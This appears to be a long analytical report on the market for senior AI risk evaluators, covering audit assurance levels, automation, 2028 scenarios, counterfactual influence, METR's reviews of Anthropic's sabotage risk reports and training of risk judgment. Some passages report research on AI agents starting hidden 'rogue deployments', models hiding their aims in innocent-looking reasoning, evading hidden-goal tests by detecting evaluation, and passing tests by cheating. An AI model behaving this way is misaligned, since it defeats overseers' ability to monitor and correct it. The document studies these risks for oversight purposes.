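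Requiring approval before release would probably add the most senior jobs, because an official would have to reach a conclusion about every covered model. Placing government evaluators inside each company would add almost as many. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. Trump still opposed federal legislation in September, and Duball said Congress was at an impasse.

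The federal government already reviews some models, though no law requires it. The executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give security agencies early access, for up to 30 days, to models with strong hacking ability. The agencies cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The framework for these reviews was confidential in September, when policy advocates asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). As long as it stays confidential, outsiders cannot train anyone specifically for the reviews or tell how many evaluators the reviews employ.

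### How much auditing is enough

The amount of work also depends on how thorough an audit has to be. In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. Their cost estimates are rough, and their dates for levels 3 and 4 assume that serious investment begins soon.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost | Feasible from |
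|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, mostly from outside, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some model internals, decision records, staff across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
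| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks that can expose deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

A level 1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says, and might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers use, which can expose carelessness and selective reporting. A level 3 audit should catch most deliberate concealment, and a level 4 audit is meant to satisfy even a rival government.

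Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 "the peak of current practices" and count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage among the first examples. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. Practice has probably advanced since January. The six METR staff inside Anthropic have the sort of access level 2 requires, although Anthropic still controls much of what METR can publish.

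Raising the level of audits could create more work than auditing more companies. If six companies each bought one level 1 audit a year at $500,000, they would spend $3 million a year. Permanent level 3 oversight, at perhaps $4 million a year each, would cost them $24 million, eight times as much. The companies could easily afford it. Anthropic and Accenture alone expect to invest at least $400 million a year between them in evaluation capacity.

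Qualified people are harder to find than money. Brundage and colleagues say that there are few technical experts and that many of them own shares in the companies they would audit. Barring all of these shareholders might leave too few auditors, so the researchers would bar them only from leading audits of companies whose shares they own, and would let recent employees work on narrow technical questions. They also recommend recruiting academics, including doctoral students, who have many of the necessary skills and fewer conflicts of interest.

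Other independence rules could affect which organisations do the hiring. In financial auditing, regulators often worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only the six signatories of the accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% from each and exceed either limit. A large accounting or consulting firm with thousands of other clients would not have this problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Without one, the rule would favour large firms over specialists.

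Lawsuits could shrink the supply further. An auditor whose honest report cuts a developer's value by billions might face a claim far larger than its fee, and so might reasonably refuse to examine the riskiest systems. The paper therefore proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

### Who counts as an auditor

The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two professions. Auditors from firms that certify security and privacy controls know how to collect evidence, sample records and check that a procedure was carried out. Specialist evaluators such as METR know how to test what a model can do. Whether the accord produces senior evaluation roles will depend largely on which profession the companies choose.

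Commercial auditors want the government or the industry to set rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another commercial auditor, adds that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

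Desai is right about the gap but has a commercial interest in the proposed remedies. Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited assurance of AI systems, and the remedies include minimum qualifications and independent quality review, requirements that established audit firms are well placed to meet. Still, Desai holds that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary, and that neither is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

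In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations call for every frontier company to embed several evaluation organisations, each with deep technical expertise in a particular risk. They want the evaluators to keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company. The last condition would be a problem for a consulting firm that also helps its clients adopt the company's models. Specialist evaluators would benefit from such a rule, just as Schellman would benefit from accreditation.

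Politics may matter as much as competence. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much of AI safety. A candidate whose training and references all come from that movement faces a risk that a government scientist or security auditor does not.

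If the audit firms win most of the work, employment in AI auditing could grow quickly while the number of senior evaluation roles barely increases. If the firms instead led the work but brought in specialists to report on dangerous capabilities, that would create some senior roles, but not many, since one specialist could advise on several audits a year.

### What automation does to the numbers

AI can reduce the hours a senior person spends on each evaluation, but it can also make evaluations cheap enough that people order more of them. The number of jobs depends on both:

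senior jobs = evaluations per year × senior hours per evaluation ÷ hours one person works in a year

Suppose organisations complete 120 evaluations a year, and each takes 600 hours of senior time. That is 72,000 hours of work, enough for 45 people if each has 1,600 hours a year available. If evaluations rise fivefold to 600, but AI cuts the senior time for each by 80%, to 120 hours, the total is still 72,000 hours and employment stays at 45.

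Small changes to these assumptions make a large difference:

| Evaluations per year | Senior hours fall by 50% | Fall by 80% | Fall by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 45 jobs | 18 | 9 |
| Rise fivefold | 113 | 45 | 23 |
| Rise tenfold | 225 | 90 | 45 |

The last few steps of automation reduce the number of jobs by the largest proportion. If the number of evaluations stays the same, cutting the human time per evaluation by 90% instead of 80% halves the number of jobs, because the time left falls from 120 hours to 60. With a 95% cut, the number of evaluations would have to rise twentyfold to keep 45 people employed.

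Reducing senior time alone is unlikely to increase the number of audits fivefold. Suppose a level 1 audit costs $500,000, including $150,000 for senior staff. Cutting their hours by 80% would lower the price to $380,000, and few customers would order five times as many audits for a 24% discount. If AI instead removed 80% of the other costs, the price would fall by more than half, to $220,000, and each additional audit would need as much senior time as before. Automation therefore helps senior employment while it mostly replaces execution work, as it has so far, but hurts it once it starts to replace senior judgment.

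The number of conclusions that someone has to sign depends more on how often developers release stronger models and how many separate bodies must give an opinion than on the price of tests. If six companies each release two such models a year and assess each for four kinds of risk, their own staff must reach 48 conclusions a year. Requiring two outside organisations to assess every risk as well would add 96, tripling the total with no change in the price of tests. Senior employment therefore depends more on the decisions of legislators and companies than on the cost of testing.

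Two other developments could keep senior hours from falling as fast as the technology allows. Frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, and new methods take more thought than familiar ones. Second, Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusion to expire when the system changes materially, with automated monitoring to detect the change. Monitoring needs few people until it raises an alarm, but then someone has to decide whether the old conclusion still holds. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower the cost of audits, though rising stakes might lead auditors to spend the savings on more computing power, which would not employ more senior people.

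### Three scenarios for 2028

All three scenarios start from the illustrative 120 evaluations a year and 45 senior roles. The inputs are guesses.

In the **paper audits** scenario, the companies keep the accord's promises by hiring firms to check their controls, but ask those firms few questions about dangerous capabilities. Congress passes nothing, and developers in Europe make full use of the exceptions. The number of evaluations that need a senior conclusion still doubles because companies release stronger models more often, but AI systems write most of the assessments, senior hours fall by 80%, and about 18 roles remain.

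In a patchwork scenario, the European Commission enforces the AI Act, most leading developers give specialist evaluators access, and some governments rebuild their testing bodies, but no country requires approval before release. The number of evaluations triples. Senior hours per evaluation fall by only half, because AI still does poorly at choosing threat models and designing tests. This would produce about 68 senior roles.

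In a mandate scenario, the United States or the EU responds to a serious incident by requiring several independent bodies to assess every frontier model. The number of evaluations rises sixfold while the senior hours needed for each fall by half, which gives 135 roles. Employers would struggle to fill that many in two years, so some would probably appoint less experienced people or accept shallower reviews.

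The patchwork seems the most likely of the three, at perhaps 45%. Paper audits might have a 35% chance, since they require only that companies do the minimum and that AI keeps improving. A mandate has a 20% chance, mainly because little time is left to pass a law and put it into effect before the end of 2028. The average weighted by these probabilities is about 64 roles, or 19 more than today.

That is a somewhat better market for an individual than the present one, but a smaller change for a funder. Adding 19 posts over two years and replacing the 11 or so people who leave each year would create roughly 20 openings a year, so a programme that trained 200 people a year would still produce ten for each opening.

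If the companies name their auditors, the names will be early evidence of which scenario is under way. Published contracts would be better evidence because they would show whether anyone has asked the auditors to assess how dangerous the models are.

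## How much influence a senior evaluator has

Even with about 20 openings a year, a training programme might be justified if the people who filled them changed what companies did with dangerous models. But these people often make much less difference than the importance of the post suggests, because someone else in the role would have made most of the same findings, and many findings don't change what companies do.

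### An example with numbers

For one year's work, counterfactual influence is roughly

assessments × F × D × S × (1 − R)

- F is the chance that the evaluator finds something important that everyone else on the case would miss.
- D is the chance that the finding changes the decision.
- S is the stakes, meaning the harm that the changed decision avoids.
- R is replaceability, the chance that the runner-up for the job would have made the same finding and won the same argument.

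Suppose the lead reviewer at an outside organisation completes four assessments a year, with F at 10% and D at 20%. The reviewer's findings then change 0.08 decisions a year, or about one every twelve years. If R is 75%, only 0.02 changes a year happen because this reviewer has the job instead of the runner-up. Suppose also that each changed decision strengthens safeguards enough to cut the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by 1 in 10,000. Each change then saves 100 lives on average, so choosing this reviewer over the runner-up saves an average of two lives a year. Few jobs do as well, but this reviewer would probably retire without changing any decision that the runner-up wouldn't also have changed.

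These inputs are invented, and S is the hardest to estimate. If S is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the answer. Replaceability is easier to overlook. If a more powerful post raised D to 60% but attracted such good applicants that R rose to 95%, its holder would account for 0.012 changed decisions a year, fewer than the reviewer in the weaker post.

In a field short of people, a post may stay empty if a good evaluator doesn't fill it. R is then the chance that existing staff would have covered the gap. An evaluator's influence can also be negative, for example if they hold back a harmless model or wrongly reassure colleagues who would otherwise have kept looking for problems.

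### Five powers, from publishing to blocking

D depends heavily on what the role allows its holder to do.

| Power | What the holder can do | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an opinion | Tell the public whether the company's case holds up | Outside reviewers such as METR |
| Advise | Comment before the company decides | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group; government testers with early access; outside reviewers who receive drafts |
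| Require a reply | Make the company answer, or submit to a review | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps govern the company |
| Delay | Hold up training or release until more work is done | Company leaders |
| Block | Refuse permission | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; its board and the Trust in one situation |

Of the jobs that training as an evaluator might lead to, company risk lead has the most influence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on development and deployment, interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy where it is unclear, and proposes changes to it. The approval role seems to include the power to block a decision, but Anthropic's procedure for Risk Reports has no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Members of OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations.

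Board members can have strong powers, but at Anthropic they and the trustees usually see the evidence only after the executives have decided. How much influence the board committees promised under the White House accord will have depends on what each company lets them stop.

American government testers can only advise. A developer that volunteers a model for early review may accept a short delay, but it can also decline to take part. Outside reviewers have the least formal power, but their published criticism can matter more than private advice because legislators and customers can see it and act on it.

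Companies do sometimes delay releases and training runs. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra when its own evaluators could not rule out critical hacking ability, which is probably the clearest recent case of an evaluation changing a decision. After the Hugging Face break-in, it also put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards, according to a letter to Anthropic from members of Congress, released by the Office of Rep. Casar. The members ask whether Anthropic will hold back comparable runs or releases until METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's own incidents. They also complain that Anthropic would not provide information they had already requested, so even legislators could not compel a reply by letter.

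### What Anthropic changed after METR's reviews

Anthropic argues in its sabotage risk reports that its models are unlikely to take harmful autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the first report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, between August and October 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how its staff read the unredacted text and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. They also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by publication.

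One of Anthropic's answers wrongly said that its training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to make its reasoning look innocent, which may hide its aims from anyone who reads it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The company said that METR's questions had exposed an internal miscommunication and that working with METR had sped up changes in its practices.

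This is good evidence that an outsider can find something that the company's own staff, who knew far more about the training, had missed. The reviewer only had to ask a precise question and then request details about the answer. Another careful reviewer might have done the same, which would make R fairly high. But without an outside review, the mistake might have stayed in the report.

Over the whole review, METR's count of significant issues fell from six to three and its count of minor ones from 17 to nine. Anthropic probably fixed more issues than these net figures show, because METR also added new ones to its list.

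The second review covered the report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published on February 10, 2026. METR began its official review the next day, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent a draft review on February 25. METR explains in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it dropped two significant issues and six minor ones because of Anthropic's revised text of March 3. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not explained clearly enough which abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

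METR's two main objections still stood after the revision. It thought Anthropic's tests for hidden goals might fail on a model that could tell it was in a test, and it distrusted the staff survey that it later criticised in the section on automated research. Even so, METR agreed in both reviews that the risk was very low.

Neither review could have affected the decision to release the model, because customers were already using it. METR counted several weeks of public use without a major incident among its reasons for confidence in Opus 4.6. METR may still have influence even though it agreed with the company, since a reviewer who thinks the company is right has no reason to demand a different decision. But neither review shows what would happen if METR thought a model was too dangerous to release. The reviews do show that reviewers can change a company's stated reasoning and, as with the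 training mistake, what the company knows about its own models.

Anthropic also had a general veto over publication of the second review. It did not use the veto, though METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how the company trains its models. METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the February version, because that was the version it first received.

### Access to internal models at four companies

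METR obtained much better access for a broader exercise in early 2026, which it described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but it thought the agents could not yet make these hard to shut down.

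The timing was also better, because METR tied the assessment to the companies rather than to particular releases and could therefore examine models before the public had them. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they kept three other kinds of control:

- Each could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.
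- Each could redact or anonymise that information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.
- Each received a draft a week before publication. METR described this as notice rather than a request for approval, but made small edits in response to comments.

Because companies could leave silently, readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn because the findings were embarrassing. METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected its judgment. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

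Those choices may have been reasonable, since a reviewer can't find anything after losing access. But they mean that METR's independence depends on more than money. Anthropic wants reviewers whose income, reputation and success do not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. METR's income meets that standard because it comes from donations, but few evaluators of frontier models could build a reputation without the companies' cooperation.

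### The August report and the power to ask for a review

Since April 29, 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, and its approval is necessary for the choice of reviewer. It did not request a review of the August report, as The Next Web and Mowshowitz both noted. Mowshowitz would have the Trust do so next time. The trustees may have had good reasons, and less than four months had passed since they gained the power, so this is weak evidence that they will never use it. (METR did review the company's assessment of misaligned models in October, two months after the report came out.)

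Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if the report covers a model that the company has concluded is past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. In August the company concluded that no model had crossed that threshold, so it had no duty to have outsiders check that conclusion, however much it redacted.

People inside the company had more influence. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web reports that senior staff had argued on both sides. The public account doesn't show that the new rating changed a decision about any model, so winning that argument may have had little practical effect.

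The account of this disagreement came from an AI model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had given it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The model judged one section too reassuring and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic called its criticisms fair and published the report without addressing all of them. Human evaluators should consider this when they estimate R, because the alternative to hiring them may be a model with more access than any outsider gets. It also shows that D remains low, even with wide access and a published opinion, if the company can go ahead anyway.

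Rewriting a threshold can matter more than measuring a model against it. On May 26, shortly before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the threat it was worried about. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, while the new one covers AI that can stand in for scarce human experts. In August the company said that its models might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Whoever drafted the new wording therefore probably had more influence on the verdict about Mythos 5 than anyone who scored its tests. Mowshowitz thinks replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes.

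### How the US testing centre lost its place

A government evaluator can lose influence for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. In spring 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, announced new agreements to test companies' models. Officials were soon told to take the announcement down, while the White House was working out its executive order on AI, according to a person who spoke to Axios.

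President Trump signed the order on June 2. It authorises the National Security Agency to decide when a model is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model" (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). That label determines which models the voluntary reviews cover. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer Axios's questions about why the order left the centre out.

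The centre's staff had spent years learning to test models. The order left their skills intact, but it probably made their findings much less likely to change a federal decision, at least on hacking ability. Some of that influence moved to the security agencies. An NSA official who helps decide which models are covered may now have more say than the whole Commerce centre, though only over reviews that companies agree to undergo. For someone choosing where to work, this is a reason to prefer skills that several employers want over expertise in one agency's procedures. An incident or a new president could also restore the centre's role.

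### The dismissals at OpenAI

A senior evaluator's influence inside a company ends when they leave the job. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied dismissing the three over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no details of what they had done.

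The researchers dispute this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warns that how OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

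The public evidence does not settle who is right. The researchers could have broken a legitimate rule, and OpenAI could also have enforced it more harshly because their work was inconvenient. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an outside reviewer. That lowers F for people who never worked at OpenAI, because outsiders often learn from insiders what to ask for.

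Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy, and not to impose agreements that discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. It also shares each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, so an executive who wanted to hide a problem would need many people to stay silent. The promised protections might not cover an employee accused of passing confidential material to an outsider.

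### Lending credibility or setting standards

A cynic would say that evaluators mostly lend credibility to decisions companies have already made. METR's reviews of the sabotage reports came after release and agreed with the company. A reader who commented on METR's summary of the four-company exercise argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. If so, good evaluators could do harm by making a weak process look trustworthy.

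Reviewers find more than the cynic allows, though the cynic is right about their formal powers. Their review forced Anthropic to correct its account of its own training and published a list of the remaining weaknesses, which a review that served only to reassure the public would not have done. METR's agreement with a conclusion is informative if METR would be willing to disagree in public. But nobody has yet seen METR declare a frontier model too dangerous to release, so outsiders cannot tell how the company would respond to that.

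The more hopeful view is that early evaluators matter mainly through the rules they leave behind. For example, safety frameworks began as METR's idea, and California now legally requires large developers to have them. Anthropic says it wanted its policy to be an example other companies could draw on, and that it used the 2025 sabotage report to pilot a process for internal and external review.

Anthropic's present policy asks outside reviewers to cover four subjects: whether the report contains enough information, how rigorous the reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and how to reduce the risk. METR's pilot review used the same four headings. The two organisations seem to have worked out the format together, since Anthropic had asked METR to judge redactions by criteria that also appear in the policy.

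The terms of access improved too. In March 2026 Anthropic could veto METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report. In May none of the four companies had a right to approve the joint report. Anthropic's policy now lets outside reviewers publish anything in a formal review except confidential information. Future reviewers will benefit from these terms without having negotiated them.

A rule can affect many decisions at once, so even a small effect on each may add up to more changed decisions than a single reviewer's findings produce. In the earlier illustration, six companies reached 48 conclusions about risk each year. A new rule about evidence that changed 1% of those would change 0.48 decisions a year. Even if there was a 90% chance that someone else would have written much the same rule, the evaluator who wrote it would account for about 0.05 changed decisions a year, more than twice as many as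 the reviewer in the first example. The rule might also last for years after the evaluator left. But companies can rewrite good rules, as Anthropic's changes to its thresholds show, and a bad rule would spread just as widely.

The hopeful view seems closer to the truth for people who started between 2023 and 2026, when a few staff at METR and the AI companies were inventing the procedures. It is less convincing for someone who starts training now. Officials and companies have not yet settled the rules on auditors' qualifications and independence, but they may do so within a year or two. A virologist or security researcher who joins an evaluation organization next spring might help write those rules, but a student who qualifies in 2030 will more likely have to apply them.

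## Whether risk judgment can be learned

Anyone applying those rules in 2030 will need good judgment, which years in the job may not provide. Senior evaluators may have a skill that others could learn, or they may only have been in the field longer. Funding a course could help only in the first case, because a course can't give people seniority any faster.

Psychologists have studied the same problem in older professions. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), compared their opposite experiences of experts. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who saw a workable plan at once, and Klein's colleagues had studied nurses who noticed infections in newborn babies before the blood tests came back positive. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and went on feeling sure of the assessments even after results from the training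 school showed that they predicted almost nothing. The two expected to disagree, but concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular, so that the signs an expert can notice have a stable relationship with what happens next.
2. The expert has had enough chance to learn those signs, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Poker is regular because good bets pay off over many hands, but long-term political forecasting and picking individual shares are not. If either condition fails, experience can make experts confident without making them accurate, and they can't judge their accuracy by how sure they feel.

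Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Auditors, for example, are good at checking hard data, such as the money customers owe a firm, but may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Risk evaluators' expertise is probably fractionated too, so it makes more sense to apply the two conditions to each of their decisions than to the job as a whole.

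### How much feedback each decision gets

| Decision | Is the environment regular? | When feedback arrives |
|---|---|---|
| What nobody tested | Fairly, since test scores tend to follow trends | Within months, when someone runs the test |
| Conflicting evidence | Partly, but the mix of evidence changes with each model | Months later, if a retest settles the matter |
| Validity of the test | Partly | Rarely, after an expensive realistic trial |
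| Threat model | Partly, since attackers repeat some methods | After an incident, or never |
| Acceptable risk | Does not apply | Never, since no event can show the answer was right |

Predicting the next model's test results comes closest to meeting both conditions. An evaluator who predicted in June 2026 that Mythos 5 would beat Mythos Preview on Anthropic's root-cause test would have learned by August that Mythos 5 scored lower. Each new model provides dozens of such results.

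Feedback on whether a test is valid takes far more money and time to get. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether that meant a novice could use it to do laboratory work. The trial with 153 novices was meant to find out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that over eight weeks, 5.2% of those with AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial said it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare. Even if a new trial ran about every six months, as the account proposes, a trainee would see only about two such results a year.

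Evaluators get almost no feedback on their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities. An evaluator who believes the lower figure would expect a 97% chance of ten years without such an epidemic, and one who believes the higher figure would expect 86%, so ten years without one would barely help show which of them is right.

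Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them and made his predictions seem right. Evaluators face the opposite problem, because a warning that leads a company to add strong safeguards may prevent the harm. The warning then looks like a false alarm, and an evaluator who learned from that experience would become less careful after each success.

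A supervisor can check whether a trainee's judgments about acceptable risk are consistent, even though nobody can train people to make accurate ones. People often reach a different conclusion when they see the same case twice, so a trainee could judge a case in spring and again in autumn, with the names changed.

### What the forecasting experiments found

The best evidence that people can learn judgment comes from forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues entered a team of volunteers and ran randomised experiments on them. The volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012.

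Their accuracy measure, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome, then adds these up. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, gave some volunteers about 45 minutes of training in probability. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed all four years of the tournament and found that trained forecasters scored between 6% and 12% better than untrained ones each year. In the first year, the training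 improved the average score from 0.42 to 0.38, where lower is better. On yes-or-no questions, that is like always giving the right answer a 56% chance instead of 54%. The gain is small, but the training took less than an hour and its effect lasted for months.

Working in a team helped more. These are the average scores in the second year for forecasts made in the middle of a question's life:

| Group | Brier score |
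|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.39 |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.32 |
| In a team, trained | 0.28 |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 |

Mellers and colleagues assigned people to training and teams mostly at random, so those differences are good evidence that training and teamwork affect scores. The superforecasters, however, were the best 2% from the first year, and the researchers put them together in elite teams, so their score reflects talent and good colleagues as well as practice. They did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if they had just been lucky.

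In the second year, untrained forecasters who had already spent a year in the tournament were no more accurate than untrained newcomers, with both groups scoring 0.39. People who revised their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate, but they chose how often to revise, so they may simply have been keener or better informed.

Talent also matters. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes the best forecasters as open-minded and good at spotting patterns, and says they treated forecasting as a skill that needs deliberate practice. Training, practice, ability and motivation together explained only 10% to 20% of the differences in accuracy that Chang and colleagues measured. People who run a training programme should therefore expect to improve most participants a little and to find a few who are very good.

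### Why superforecasters did worse on AI

Skill at predicting politics has not carried over well to AI. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, sometimes badly. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

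An earlier tournament supports the same conclusion. In 2022, superforecasters and specialists predicted AI's scores on four tests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, while specialists gave them 24.6%.

But the order was reversed in the laboratory trial, where the median superforecaster came closer to the result than the median virologist. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median superforecaster expected 16% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and the median virologist expected 40%. The actual figure was 5.2%. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

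One explanation for all three results is that superforecasters expect less change than specialists do. This helps them when a new technology disappoints and hurts them when it advances quickly, so neither group has shown a general skill at judging AI. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue.

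Todd's own record shows what people can learn from feedback on AI forecasts. Todd predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Todd attributed the early misses to assuming that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again, and to treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and the forecasts became more accurate. This is only one person scoring a handful of their own predictions, but a general course in probability would not have taught either lesson.

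Success at such predictions may not carry over to the bigger risks. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate with people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody knows which estimates were right, so practice could still improve the larger judgments, but an employer can't use a good record of predicting test scores to decide whose view of catastrophe to trust.

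AI systems can also learn from scored predictions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between the best of them and professional forecasters. The judgments easiest to teach people are therefore likely to be among the first that AI learns. Training people in them makes sense mainly if it also improves the judgments that nobody can score.

### If AI does the junior work

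Junior testing has been a natural way into senior evaluation. Someone who builds tasks and reads hundreds of pages of transcripts soon finds that an apparent failure was caused by a broken tool, or that a model passed by cheating. This gives them quick, clear feedback on how test results can be misleading. If AI agents do that work, an employer has less reason to hire beginners and may later have nobody to promote. Each employer can also save money by hiring experienced people instead of training beginners, but if every employer does this, there will be nobody training them.

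Other professions are starting to face the problem. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *AI-Enabled Internal Audit Certificate Program* reports that 39% of internal auditors use AI and another 41% plan to start within a year. Those figures don't measure how many junior tasks AI has taken over. In medicine, AI may have weakened the unaided skill of the experienced doctors in the colonoscopy study, and a trainee who always works with the software might never acquire that skill. In software, Anthropic's new engineers presumably learn more by checking Claude's code than by writing their own.

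The loss of junior work may matter less than it seems, because that work taught only part of the job. Fixing broken tests teaches people to doubt a score, but not how to weigh the opinions of 16 colleagues or decide how much danger the public should have to accept. The tournament veterans also show that a year of experience doesn't necessarily improve judgment.

AI could also give beginners more practice than their predecessors had. A reviewer who completes four assessments a year sees 40 cases in a decade. If AI agents rebuilt the files of old evaluations with the conclusions removed, a trainee could work through one a week, or more than 40 in the first year.

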